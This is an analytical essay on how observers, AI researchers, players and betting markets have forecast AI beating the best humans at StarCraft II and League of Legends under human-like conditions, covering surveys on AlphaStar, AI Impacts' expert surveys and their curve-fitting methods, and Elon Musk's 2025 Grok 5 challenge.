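The survey is decent evidence of what one fairly well-informed group thought just after the broadcast, but weak evidence of what experts believed and even weaker evidence of when the agent would arrive. The survey's vague wording also makes the forecast hard to score unless the result is very clear. Metaculus' *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?* (2019), a question on a public forecasting site, at least specified the opponent's rank and a final date.

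### Were people surprised by AlphaStar?

Korzekwa also asked whether people had expected to see a StarCraft II agent as good as AlphaStar by then.

| When they had expected it | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Earlier | 1 |
| Around that time | 8 |
| Later | 7 |
| No expectation either way | 4 |

Among the 16 people who had an expectation, the median person had expected the win at about the time it happened. The expertise-weighted mean was nine months later. Korzekwa suspected that some people had once expected a longer wait but changed their minds in 2016 when they learned that DeepMind was working on the game.

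Years of progress reports had prepared anyone paying attention for AlphaStar. The machine-learning researcher Irpan (2019) found it less of a shock than OpenAI's earlier one-on-one Dota 2 program, because nobody outside OpenAI had known that the company was working on Dota, whereas DeepMind had given talks and published papers about StarCraft II. DeepMind had hidden only how good its agent was, which did surprise Irpan. To keep the secret, staff even made TLO and MaNa cover their team clothing with DeepMind hoodies so that nobody in the office would guess what was happening.

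The survey may understate how surprised people were, because respondents reported their old expectations after they knew the result, when it is easy to believe they had seen it coming. Irpan remembered making a much larger error than the respondents reported. In 2016, Irpan already knew about DeepMind's project but thought that beating a professional would take five to ten years, and it took just under three.

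Seven respondents had expected AlphaStar's level of play to come later, and only one had expected it sooner. People who have just been too pessimistic may well shorten their next forecast, sometimes too much. The survey can't show whether that happened here.

### Why expect a fair win so soon?

Respondents thought the matches had unfairly favoured AlphaStar, and all of them thought its control of units in battle had been an important factor. Some would not rate it as equal to the best humans, despite its 10–0 record in December.

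Korzekwa asked respondents to rate 12 possible reasons for AlphaStar's results against MaNa, from 1 ("not at all important") to 5 ("extremely important"). Peak APM and camera control received the highest ratings, and the choice of map and professional received the lowest. Because of these ratings, Korzekwa studied speed and the camera in detail.

The forecast looks quite bold. The group believed that AlphaStar's advantages in speed and camera view had done the most to decide the matches. Yet the typical member expected that within about two years, an agent working from pixels would be clearly better than the best humans without either advantage.

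Irpan offered an argument that could justify this sort of optimism. People pick up a game quickly and then spend years mastering it, but reinforcement learning seems to do the reverse. Getting an agent to learn anything useful takes a long time, but after that it may need only more data and training time. DeepMind took almost three years to build an agent that could beat TLO, and then needed only about another week of training to beat MaNa. By this reasoning, DeepMind had already done the hard part by January 2019.

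I find this more convincing for an agent whose interface stays the same. More training helps an agent improve at its current task, but replacing its lists of units with a picture changes the task. Irpan called AlphaStar's access to raw game data an "almost unfixable problem" unless DeepMind was willing to take on computer vision. The people with machine-learning experience whom Korzekwa spoke to were less worried, and gave the impression that playing from the screen was not out of reach. Neither side had test results to support its view. Korzekwa was equally unsure whether winning at a clearly human pace would be very difficult or would take only a couple more weeks of training.

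### What happened to a more precise forecast?

In *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2* (22 February 2019), Irpan predicted that within a year AlphaStar would be able to beat any professional in a best-of-five match, with any pairing of races and on any set of maps, if DeepMind removed only its view of the whole map. Irpan thought this was less likely, but still over 50% likely, if DeepMind also capped AlphaStar's bursts of speed at around 700 actions per minute.

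These predictions were stricter about races and maps than Korzekwa's question, but more lenient about the interface, because AlphaStar could keep reading game data. The speed cap was generous too. Irpan chose 700 APM because it seemed roughly in line with MaNa's numbers, but MaNa had reached his peak outside combat. The cap would have stopped the bursts of 900 APM or more that viewers reported, but it would have left AlphaStar about twice as fast as a professional in a fight.

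Irpan became more confident in July, when Blizzard announced the ladder games, and expected AlphaStar to beat everyone it met there. But even the final version lost about a third of its games. In November, *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* (Irpan, 2019) called the July forecast "rather decidedly wrong". Irpan had taken the announcement as a sign that the agent was already unbeatable, because DeepMind usually announced things only when it was very confident in them. In hindsight, Irpan wrote, DeepMind may have disclosed the games partly for legal reasons and been confident only that the agent was worth testing.

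With about three months left, Irpan also lowered the estimate for the version with a speed cap, from perhaps 55% to 45%. That is a small change given how far the ladder agents were from beating every professional. The 45% applied only if DeepMind was still working hard on AlphaStar, and Irpan no longer knew whether it was.

In February, Irpan expected DeepMind to continue until nobody could doubt that machine learning could beat professionals under reasonable conditions. There was already reason to question whether it would pursue the agent in Korzekwa's survey. Shortly after the January broadcast, a member of the public asked whether DeepMind would train an agent on pixels alone, with a physical mouse and keyboard, and Vinyals replied that there were no current plans to do so. In the autumn, orthonormal's post *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019) quoted Silver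 saying that the laboratory "may rest at this point" instead of trying to reach the level of the very best players.

Korzekwa's question did not distinguish between how long the work would take and whether anyone would do it. A respondent who said "two years" may have meant that DeepMind could build such an agent in two years if it tried, or that it actually would. The distinction may have seemed unimportant in early 2019, since DeepMind had spent years on the game and had just beaten two professionals.

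## What did AI researchers predict about play from the screen alone?

In 2016, more than two years before AlphaStar's first matches, AI Impacts and its collaborators asked researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences when a well-funded laboratory could build each of 32 AI systems if it chose to. One of these systems would beat the best StarCraft II players by watching the screen. The typical researcher thought there was an even chance that a laboratory could build it within five years, or by the middle of 2021.

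*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first results, and AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the answers in more detail. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a related survey from 2019. AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in October 2025, reports both rounds.

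| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | StarCraft II question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Answered by 24 people |
| 2019 | 296 new respondents, after exclusions | 20% | Not put to the new respondents |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Same wording as 2016 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Same wording, about 250 answers |

Only 24 people answered the StarCraft II question in 2016, because each person in AI Impacts' surveys received four of the tasks, chosen at random. The forecast therefore has less support than the surveys' total numbers of respondents suggest.

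### What would the agent have to do?

The agent had to win at least half of its games against the best human players, "given a video of the screen". AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* kept the video condition. AlphaStar never met that condition, because even the ladder version read lists of units. An agent limited to the screen would also have to move the in-game camera.

However, the question set no limit on speed. An agent that watched the screen and gave 2,000 commands a minute would qualify, even if it won by controlling its soldiers in ways no human could. It could also send those commands without a mouse. The lack of a speed limit also weakens the camera restriction, since an agent that could move the view around the map many times a second would miss very little.

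The researchers were forecasting an easier milestone than the one in Korzekwa's survey. Their agent had to win only half its games against the best humans, which would make it their equal, while Korzekwa's had to play at human speed and be very clearly better than them. Neither question specified the amount of practice, the races or the maps.

Some respondents may not have noticed the condition about the screen. Even Zhang and colleagues, who were writing about these milestones, mistakenly described AlphaStar as "using video input", and the only shortfall they mentioned was that it had not beaten the very best players. A respondent who made the same mistake would have been forecasting a stronger AlphaStar, without accounting for the added difficulty of playing from the screen.

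AI Impacts counted a task as "feasible" once a leading lab could build the system in under a year, and it told respondents to ignore whether any lab would try.

If the task became feasible in June 2021, a lab that started work then might not have had a winning agent until the following spring. If no lab started, there would never be a match. DeepMind's decision to stop working on StarCraft II therefore makes the forecast much harder to check, because someone has to judge what a lab could have built, but it doesn't make the forecast wrong.

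Most of the people who made that judgement did not work at such labs. In the 2016 survey, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with some overlap. They knew machine learning well, but many would have had to guess what a company with far more money and computers than they had could do in a year.

### What did they answer in 2016?

AI Impacts asked half the respondents in how many years the task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible (the *fixed-probabilities framing*). It asked the other half how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (the *fixed-years framing*).

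The median answers for StarCraft II were:

| Fixed probabilities | Median answer | Fixed years | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance | 2 years | Within 10 years | 70% |
| 50% chance | 5 years | Within 20 years | 90% |
| 90% chance | 10 years | Within 50 years | 99% |

One group put the chance of success within ten years at 90% and the other put it at 70%, though the groups should have held much the same views because AI Impacts assigned the framings at random. With only 12 people in each group, some of the gap could be luck, but on most of the other tasks, too, people gave later forecasts when the survey supplied the years.

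The years themselves may have influenced the answers. Someone asked for a probability at 10, 20 and 50 years may take this as a hint that the task could plausibly take decades. The 2019 survey offers a small test, because Zhang and colleagues changed the fixed years for individual tasks to 1, 5 and 10. For the puzzle game Angry Birds, the median respondent given those years put the chance at 50% within one year, while the median respondent asked when the chance would reach 50% said two years. The usual effect was reversed when the years were closer, which fits the explanation, although each group had only about 20 people and this is one task.

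Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance on which framing produces better forecasts, so they weighted both equally. This is a reasonable compromise, but if both framings bias forecasts in the same direction, the average will be biased too.

The medians also hide a lot of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tabulated the 2016 answers again, and their figures show the range:

| Question | Lowest answer | Middle half of answers | Highest answer |
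|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 2 | 4 to 8.5 | 60 |
| Chance within 10 years | 5% | 20% to 83% | 100% |

The researchers disagreed too widely for "AI researchers expected it in five years" to describe them well. One was certain that the task would be feasible by 2026, and another thought it had a one in twenty chance.

Their table also gives medians of 55%, 85% and 97% for the fixed-years framing, while AI Impacts published 70%, 90% and 99%. Neither source explains the difference, but one missing person could account for it. With 12 answers, the median is halfway between the sixth and the seventh. If AI Impacts left out one of the more pessimistic people, the old seventh answer would become the median. This would produce all three differences if the sixth and seventh answers were 40% and 70% for ten years, 80% and 90% for twenty, and 95% and 99% for fifty, which are all plausible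 answers.

If this is what happened, one person's answers moved the headline figure by 15 percentage points. The "70% within ten years" forecast means little more than "probably more likely than not".

### Why do some summaries say five years and others six?

Five years is the median answer to just the question about a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues reported six years, which they calculated from all 24 people's answers in both framings.

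Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to these points, giving the person's implied probability for every future date. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and rise towards 100%. Two numbers define each curve. The shape determines how the probability builds up, such as whether it rises at once or after a delay, and the scale stretches the curve over a longer or shorter time. For each person, a computer looked for the shape and scale that minimised the squared gaps between the curve and the three answers.

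Take someone who gave the median answers in the fixed-probabilities framing: 10% after 2 years, 50% after 5 and 90% after 10. A shape of 3 and a scale of 1.87 fit these points almost perfectly. With that shape, the probability that the task is feasible after *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2), where *x* = *t*/1.87.

This gives 9% after two years, 50% after five and 90% after ten.

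Now take someone who gave AI Impacts' median answers in the other framing, 70%, 90% and 99%. A shape of 1 and a scale of 8.3 fit well, and the formula becomes simpler:

*F*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*t*/8.3).

This curve reaches 50% after 5.8 years. The two imaginary researchers give quite different chances of success within ten years, but their 50% dates are less than a year apart. With the other set of medians, 55%, 85% and 97%, the second researcher's 50% date would be about nine years away.

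Grace and colleagues then averaged the curves by taking the mean probability for each future date, and they reported the date at which this mean reached 50%. For the two imaginary researchers, the mean reaches 50% after about 5.2 years. The real group included people with much longer forecasts, which raised the result to six years.

This method handles extreme answers fairly well. If 11 people share the first curve and a twelfth sees almost no chance for decades, the average reaches 50% when the other 11 reach about 54.5%, which delays the date by only about four months. Averaging the years directly would give the sceptic far more influence. In the real data, the mean answer for a 50% chance was 10.8 years, more than twice the median, and the person who said 60 years contributed almost half of that mean.

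The curves still add assumptions that the respondents may not have shared. A gamma curve always approaches 100%, so it can't represent someone who thinks there is a real chance the task will never be feasible. It also starts at zero on the day of the survey, so it can't properly represent someone who thinks a lab could already do it.

The choice of method can matter much more than it did for StarCraft II. Zhang and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to each person's answers, then built a single curve from the median of everyone's shapes and the median of everyone's scales. The shape might come from one person and the scale from another, so the result need not resemble anybody's opinion. They cite evidence that this approach leads to more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers.

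For one of the other 2016 milestones, beating professional testers at all Atari games, the original method gave a 50% chance within 8.8 years, or by early 2025. The newer method used answers from the same survey, but its different arithmetic moved the date to late 2033, more than eight years later. The difference between five and six years for StarCraft II is small by comparison.

### Did later surveys move the date?

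The 50% date from the first survey was six years after that survey, in mid-2022. AI Impacts opened its second survey at almost the same time, on 12 June 2022.

The 50% date for StarCraft II had to move later unless most respondents thought the task was already feasible. The questionnaire asked how many years remained until it was feasible, so the lowest possible answer was zero. Grace and colleagues compared 18 tasks with their 2016 forecasts and found that 15 had moved later. For tasks whose 2016 dates had nearly arrived, some shift later was unavoidable.

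The 2019 survey can't fill the gap between 2016 and 2022 because it didn't ask its new respondents about StarCraft II, though it did ask about other games, including Angry Birds and Atari. Zhang and colleagues had also replaced "feasible" with "achieved and made public" to make it easier to tell whether a forecast had come true. This is a harder standard, because some lab has to do the work and announce it. A later predicted date under the new wording might therefore mean only that people expected a delay between when a lab could do something and when one did.

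For 2022 and 2023, Grace and colleagues plot each task's date on a chart. The 2023 chart orders the tasks by their 50% dates, and StarCraft II comes just before building a website that can process payments. Respondents gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build the website by 2028, so their 50% date for StarCraft II was no later than that. In 2016, researchers had expected the StarCraft agent around 2021 or 2022.

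Grace and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts had changed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. They used only the fixed-probabilities framing and compared averages after removing the most extreme answers at both ends. For StarCraft II, the average forecast wait for a 50% chance was about five months longer in 2023, with a 95% confidence interval from 11 months shorter to 22 months longer. If opinions had not changed, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance about half the time (*p* = 0.52).

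So there is no good evidence that researchers had changed their minds about how long the work would take. But the surveys were more than a year apart, so the predicted date would have moved later even if researchers still thought the agent was the same number of years away.

The 2023 survey was much larger and covered six publication venues instead of two. This probably didn't affect the StarCraft II result much, because the 50% dates for the task differed by only about six weeks between respondents from the two original conferences and those from the other four.

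The forecast moved surprisingly little, given that 2023 was the year after ChatGPT appeared and researchers had become more optimistic about many other things. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% date came forward by an average of one year. The expected wait for a bestselling novel fell by about six years in the fixed-probabilities framing, and the waits for several other language tasks also fell significantly. None of the forecasts about playing games changed significantly. Researchers may have thought that better chatbots were little help with StarCraft II, or they may have had no new results from the game.

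### Were the other kinds of help harder to remove?

In the StarCraft II question, the agent had no access to game data but could practice without limit. Other questions in the same survey allowed access to game data but limited practice, or were about whether an agent could handle a game it had not seen. The answers give some idea of which advantages researchers thought an AI would need most.

Five of them are especially relevant:

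- **New Angry Birds levels:** play levels the agent has not seen before better than the best humans. Players use a catapult to knock down structures made of blocks.
- **Half of Atari games, quickly:** beat human novices at half of the games for the old Atari console after only 20 minutes of practice, with no knowledge specific to the game.
- **All Atari games:** beat professional game testers at every one, again with no game-specific knowledge. This includes games such as Frostbite, where a player has to complete several smaller goals in order.
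- **A random computer game:** play about as well as a human novice after less than ten minutes. The agent may train on other games first.
- **Go with human practice:** beat the best players after no more games than they have played themselves.

The table compares the 2016 forecasts. The first two columns of figures give medians from AI Impacts, one for each framing. The last column gives the date Grace and colleagues calculated from the averaged curves.

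| Task | Years to a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Years to 50%, averaged curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Angry Birds levels | 4 | 90% | 3 |
| StarCraft II from the screen | 5 | 70% | 6 |
| Half of Atari games, quickly | 5 | 40% | 6.6 |
| All Atari games | 10 | 50% | 8.8 |
| Random computer game | 10 | 25% | 12.4 |
| Go with human practice | 8.5 | 10% | 17.6 |

In the comparison with Go, the question was whether a machine could learn as efficiently as a person, since AlphaGo had already beaten one of the world's best players. According to the survey, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while its opponent Lee Sedol had probably played 50,000 in his life. To meet the survey's condition, an agent would have to reach the same level with about one two-thousandth of the practice.

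Researchers expected this to take almost three times as long as playing StarCraft II from the screen. They seem to have regarded vision as a fairly ordinary engineering problem and efficient learning as a much deeper one. The low forecast for playing a random game fits this view, since the agent only has to match a beginner but has less than ten minutes to learn.

The answers under the two framings also differ most for Go. People who supplied the years put an even chance at 8.5 years, while people who supplied the probabilities gave a 10% chance within ten years and 25% within twenty. The averaged forecast of 17.6 years combines two groups who seem to have expected quite different futures. The ranking of the tasks is probably more informative than any individual date.

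In Grace and colleagues' chart of the 2023 forecasts, the six games appear in the same order as in the averaged 2016 curves, from Angry Birds to Go. By 2023, respondents thought even Go with a human amount of practice had at least a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years.

Angry Birds came first in every survey that included it. New levels prevent an agent from memorising solutions, much as unfamiliar maps would have done for AlphaStar. But the game is slower and simpler than StarCraft II, and the player has no opponent. Using their newer method, Zhang and colleagues calculated a 50% chance of AI reaching the milestone by 2020 from the 2016 answers, and by 2022 from the 2019 answers. The 2019 question was harder in one respect, because it required a public result in a particular competition.

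By the same method, the 50% date for beating professional testers at every Atari game instead moved earlier, from 2033 in the 2016 survey to 2024 in the 2019 survey, despite the stricter requirement for a public result. DeepMind's Agent57 reached the milestone in March 2020, a few months after most of the 2019 respondents had answered.

None of these tasks limited an agent's speed, and none required it to learn StarCraft II from the screen with only a human amount of practice. An agent that had to meet both conditions could not become feasible sooner than one that only had to play from the screen. Judging by the Go forecast, many of the researchers would probably have expected it to take much longer.

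## What have players, developers and forecasting sites predicted?

In March 2016, three months before AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers, two of the greatest StarCraft players said they expected humans to keep beating AI at the game. AlphaGo was beating the Go champion Lee Sedol that week, and StarCraft looked like a possible next target. Lee Young-ho, known as Flash, was cautiously confident. Lim Yo-hwan, known as Boxer, said that AI could not beat humans at StarCraft and would not reach professional level even after studying countless games.

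Both men had made their names in the original StarCraft, the predecessor of StarCraft II. Boxer's main reason was that the right strategy depends on the situation far more in StarCraft than in Go. A player has to scout, adjust to different maps and races, control units in battle and play mind games with the opponent. He admitted he didn't know how smart AlphaGo was, but said he would gladly accept a match.

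Some of this argument has held up well. When AlphaStar lost, it was often because it failed to adapt, as when MaNa kept dropping soldiers at the edge of its base. But Boxer did not account for an AI that could control its army well enough to win with mediocre strategy.

StarCraft fans who discussed the interview saw this problem at once. One argued that a computer wouldn't need good strategy, only a well-run economy and a lot of small tricks too fast for human hands. Another suggested making the AI use a simulated mouse and keyboard, with a speed limit and a short delay before it could react. Their forecasts depended heavily on such rules. One fan expected an AI to beat professionals consistently within three years, while another thought humans could keep winning until about 2030 if the AI had to play under restrictions. These were only guesses, but fans were already separating the two questions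 almost three years before AlphaStar's first match.

DeepMind's developers were cautious too. In November 2018, Oriol Vinyals told the visitor at Blizzard's convention that it was "still a bit early", about five weeks before AlphaStar beat TLO. Vinyals was not giving a forecast, and may have been avoiding a promise. But the team may also not have known how close it was, since the agents that beat TLO had trained against each other for no more than 14 days.

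### What did Elon Musk propose?

The boldest public prediction about play on human terms is for League of Legends, a game in which two teams of five players try to destroy each other's bases. Each player controls one character, called a "champion". On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a forthcoming model from his company xAI, try to beat the best human team in 2026.

Musk's two conditions were that Grok watch the monitor through a camera, with eyesight no sharper than normal human (20/20) vision, and that it react and click no faster than a human. *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* (Ngo, 2025) adds that Grok would have no direct access to the game's code or data. According to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports*, Musk also claimed that Grok 5 was designed to play "any game just by reading the instructions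 and experimenting".

These conditions are very close to the ones in Korzekwa's 2019 survey, and much stricter than those of the betting market that followed.

| | Grok 5 challenge | Korzekwa's survey | 2016 survey of AI researchers | Betting market on Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game | League of Legends | StarCraft II | StarCraft II | League of Legends |
| What the AI sees | The monitor, through a camera | Screen pixels | Video of the screen | Anything |
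| Speed | Human reactions and click rate | Human reactions and APM | No limit | No limit |
| Required result | Beat the best team | Be very clearly better than the best humans | Win at least half of games against the best humans | Beat the team T1 in one match |
| Needs a public result | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Nobody involved with AlphaStar or OpenAI Five had publicly committed to a match like this. If Grok won, it would be hard to argue that it did so only by reading the game's data or clicking faster than people can. But Musk's conditions still leave it several advantages.

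The limit on eyesight probably matters less than it seems. A person with 20/20 vision can make out details about a sixtieth of a degree across, which is about 0.17 millimetres from 60 centimetres away. The pixels on a typical 24-inch monitor are about 0.28 millimetres wide, so a camera limited to 20/20 vision could still read everything on the screen. Human eyes are only this sharp near the centre of their gaze, which covers about two centimetres of the screen at that distance. A player therefore has to keep glancing between the fight, the overview map and the health bars, while a camera sees them all at once. AlphaStar had a larger version of this advantage when it could see the whole map.

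Grok would presumably also have to move the in-game camera, which the best players do very quickly. 飯田 (2026), in *Fakerの「7秒で20回カメラ切り替え」動画が話題に*, describes a video of the screen of Lee Sang-hyeok, known as Faker. He plays for the South Korean team T1, and many people consider him the best League player ever. He switched his view 20 times in seven seconds, a rate of about 170 times a minute, though he may only keep it up for a few seconds. AlphaStar's first agents switched between areas of the map about 30 times a minute.

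It isn't clear how much Faker learned from each view. The League players whom Szabo and colleagues tested needed 556 milliseconds to choose the right response, so Faker was probably not making a new decision with every view. He may have been checking for one familiar thing, such as a missing enemy, or some of the switches may have been habit, like the pointless clicks that inflate a StarCraft player's APM. An AI would need to match what he learns from the views, which is much harder to measure than the number of switches.

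The speed condition has the same gaps as the earlier ones. "No faster than human" could refer to the speed of a simple reaction or of choosing a response, which takes much longer. Musk also limited how often Grok could click, but not how accurately. Many attacks in League of Legends travel in a straight line and miss if the target steps aside. An AI that clicked no more often than Faker but always hit the right spot would dodge and aim better than any human.

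Musk's two conditions do not cover how teammates communicate. Five people have to tell each other what they see and agree on a plan while they play. A single model controlling all five champions, or five copies sharing their information instantly, would have the "telepathy" that a journalist noticed in OpenAI Five. The conditions also do not specify which champions the teams could use or how many games they would play.

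They also set no limit on practice. The claim about reading the instructions suggests that Grok would learn quickly, but "experimenting" could mean anything from an afternoon of play to 45,000 years of games against itself. Reading the instructions isn't enough to make anyone a League champion, so what a win showed would depend heavily on how much Grok had practised.

### How did players and developers respond?

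T1, which had just won its third world championship in a row, answered "We are ready. Are you?" T1 added a clip of Faker making his usual "shh" gesture, according to *Faker, Let's Compete* (Seo, 2025). Marc Merrill, a co-founder of Riot Games, which makes League of Legends, replied "Let's Discuss :)".

Sheep Esports collected other reactions. Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng, a star of the North American league, wrote that he would shave his head if he lost to Grok and that there was "no way this would happen". Marcin "Jankos" Jankowski, another well-known player, backed Faker. Most people saw T1 as heavy favourites, many of them because of Musk's conditions.

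I wouldn't read much into the players' confident tone, since a professional gains little by announcing that a chatbot would beat him, and none of them gave a probability. But they claimed much less than Boxer, who had said that AI could not reach professional level at all. The League players doubted only that one model would win in one particular year, under conditions that no AI had met against a champion team.

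The developer miscellaneousstuff, who had spent years building AI tools for League of Legends, wrote in *TLoL* that building a bot that could play the game was entirely feasible, but that beating the world champions was a separate question. AI systems had already beaten professional teams at similar games, including Dota 2 and Honor of Kings. This challenge was different because it combined purely visual input with a general-purpose model.

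On 26 November 2025, the day after Musk's post, Surya Dantuluri reported giving Claude Opus 4.5, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, a simple instruction to play League of Legends. It clicked and typed fairly well but did not win, which Dantuluri blamed on latency. A language model like this has to process a picture of the screen, then write out its reasoning and chosen action as text, before it can act in the game. If that takes three seconds, a human opponent has had time to choose five responses. miscellaneousstuff also noticed imprecise movement and trouble telling objects apart.

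So Musk's limit on reaction time addressed critics' worry that game-playing AIs such as AlphaStar were too fast, but Grok, as a general-purpose model, was more likely to be too slow. One solution would be for the large model to plan and a small, quick network to handle the mouse. That might work well, but it would then be less clear that Grok itself had learned to play "any game".

Training would be difficult too. DeepMind had Blizzard's help and software built for connecting agents to StarCraft II. League of Legends has nothing similar for outside researchers. Riot encrypts and disguises the game's data to stop cheating, so miscellaneousstuff repeatedly had to work out where the data was stored. Riot's newer anti-cheat program, Vanguard, made this even harder. An offline simulator exists, but it copies a very old version of the game. It has only one properly working champion and lacks minions,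 the computer-controlled soldiers that march towards each base.

A model that plays from the screen still needs somewhere to practise, even though it doesn't need the hidden data. OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of Dota in ten months. Doing that at normal speed would take about 54,000 games running at once, day and night, which nobody could plausibly arrange on Riot's public servers. miscellaneousstuff concluded that a serious attempt would be far easier if Riot provided an offline copy of the game server or a connection to games on its own machines. Merrill's friendly reply therefore matters more than T1's, because T1 could agree to play but could not give xAI a way to train.

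### Where does the challenge stand in December 2026?

There is no sign that the match has taken place or been scheduled. Grok 5 is late. In November 2025, Seo reported that xAI expected to launch it in the first quarter of 2026. By September 2026, xAI had become part of Musk's company SpaceX, which released Grok 4.7 that month as its most capable language model so far, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026).

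The next model was Grok 4.8, not Grok 5. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported that Musk said on 10 November that the model had just entered reinforcement learning. Development had taken longer than expected, partly because engineers had rewritten the software used to train and run the model. Musk called Grok 4.8 a major departure from 4.7 but said he was not impressed by its current state. He planned to give a limited group of users access later that week.

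xAI may have a version of Grok 5 that it has not released, and a private model could in principle play the match. But a serious attempt would also need an agreement with Riot, a place to train, and a team willing to play before the end of the year. With less than four weeks left, the challenge will almost certainly go unmet.

The absence of a match doesn't mean that Grok tried and failed. Like DeepMind's decision to leave StarCraft II, it is little evidence of what a determined laboratory could have done. Unconfirmed rumours linked Grok to an account on the Korean League ladder that was winning 93% of its games. Even if they were true, we wouldn't know what the account could see or how fast it could act, and ladder opponents are not a champion team.

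The obvious human opponent has also changed. *G2 Esports eliminates T1 from MSI 2026 in a historic victory* (Ciocchetti, 2026) reports that T1 went out of the Mid-Season Invitational, a major international tournament, in July after losing 3–1 to the European team G2. In early November, T1 lost its world championship semi-final to Bilibili Gaming (BLG), also 3–1. *Se cortó la racha de Faker* (Gaete, 2026) reports that BLG was due to play the South Korean team Gen.G in the final on 14 November. Either way, T1 was no longer the world champion, so a Grok victory over T1 would not clearly have met Musk's goal of beating the best human team.

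### What did traders think of Grok's chances?

This difference matters for the one forecast that put a number on the challenge, Polymarket's *Will Grok AI beat T1 in 2026?*, which let people bet on the result. It pays out on "Yes" if Grok officially beats T1 at League of Legends during 2026, in either an exhibition or a competitive match. It pays out on "No" if the two never play or nobody can determine a winner by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on 31 December 2026. Official announcements from T1, X or, if it is involved, Riot are the main evidence, though a consensus of credible reports can also settle the question.

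In August 2026 the market put the chance of "Yes" at 3%, down from about 10% earlier in the year. It is tempting to read this as a 3% chance that Grok could beat T1. But the terms require two things to happen: someone has to arrange a match, and Grok has to win it. Very different opinions about Grok lead to the same price:

| Chance of a match against T1 in 2026 | Chance that Grok wins if they play | Chance of "Yes" |
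|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 3% |
| 15% | 20% | 3% |
| 60% | 5% | 3% |

By August, Grok 5 was months late and nobody had announced a match, so a trader could have thought Grok would probably win if one took place and still have bet against it. The first row may therefore be closer than the last to what traders believed about its ability.

The terms also leave out Musk's conditions. A version of Grok that read the game's data directly and reacted in a hundredth of a second would count, as would one that won a single game with simplified rules. This makes "Yes" much easier to reach than Musk's goal, except that only a win over T1 counts. If Grok met Musk's goal by beating the new world champions through a camera at human speed, people who bet on "Yes" would still lose.

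Prices this low are also imprecise estimates of probability. Someone who bought "No" at 97 cents in August would receive a dollar at the end of the year if Grok didn't win, a return of about 3% over four or five months. A savings account paying 4% a year would earn roughly half that. So some of the 3% may be payment for tying up money rather than a real chance that Grok would win.

The market was also small. By August, people had traded about $78,500 on it. Struct, a site that tracks such markets, counted 166 traders and 601 transactions when about $27,000 had been traded. That is more people than answered the StarCraft II question in 2016, and they had money at stake. But they were betting largely on whether a publicised match would happen, and expertise in AI or League of Legends helps only somewhat in predicting that.

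### What about forecasts of more general AI?

A well-known question on the forecasting site Metaculus asks when someone will publicly announce the first "weakly general AI". To qualify, a single system must be able to learn the Atari video game Montezuma's Revenge, pass for a human in conversation in a version of the Turing test, use common sense to resolve ambiguous sentences, and do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, when given images of the pages.

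In Montezuma's Revenge, the system may use only visual input and the standard controls, and it must explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. The game is hard for reinforcement learning because the player has to climb ladders, avoid traps and fetch keys before earning many points. An agent that starts by pressing buttons at random almost never scores, so it learns very little about which choices were good.

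The limit on practice makes this part of the question stricter than Musk's challenge or Korzekwa's survey. OpenAI Five played 45,000 years of Dota, or almost 400 million hours, which is about four million times the limit. A system that met the limit would have learned from an amount of practice much closer to a human's, unlike AlphaStar and OpenAI Five.

In other ways the task is far easier. No opponent can look for the agent's weaknesses, and the agent only has to explore the rooms, not beat the best humans. The game has no large map to watch through a moving camera, and the controls are a joystick and one button, so superhuman mouse aim would give no advantage.

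The forecast date for weakly general AI is also a poor guide to when an AI will learn the game. The same system has to pass all four tests, so the date depends on whichever takes longest. If forecasters expect that to be the Turing test, they may give a date years after they expect an AI to explore all 24 rooms. They may also change the date because of news about chatbots. Metaculus's 2019 question about beating a top-ten StarCraft II player avoided these problems by asking about one game and one kind of opponent.

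## What evidence would show that the caveats are gone?

Most of these forecasts use terms that people could dispute after a match. "Human-level" speed could mean the average over a whole game or the peak during a battle, and beating "the best humans" could mean winning once by luck. To prevent such disputes, the organisers would have to replace these terms with measurements and publish the passing marks beforehand.

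Vinyals and colleagues wrote that real-time matches between people and computers have "no universally accepted notion of fairness", so DeepMind set AlphaStar's limits in consultation with professionals and Blizzard. That was sensible, but an outsider can't repeat TLO's judgement that AlphaStar's control did not feel superhuman, as they could a measurement.

The agent doesn't need to play in a human style. *The Many Challenges of Human-Like Agents in Virtual Game Environments* (2025) points out that a child and an elderly person play so differently that "human-like" has no single meaning. An agent that wins with a bizarre strategy should pass if a person could also have carried it out.

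### What should the agent see?

The agent should receive the picture and sound that a player receives, and nothing else. The simplest way to guarantee this is to run it on a separate computer, connected to the machine running the game only by video, sound, mouse and keyboard. The agent would not meet this condition if it received a list of units, or a wider view of the map than the game gives human players.

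The organisers could check this in practice games by covering the overview map for ten seconds. An agent that depends on the picture should miss an attack that appears only on that map. If it responds anyway, it is getting the information some other way.

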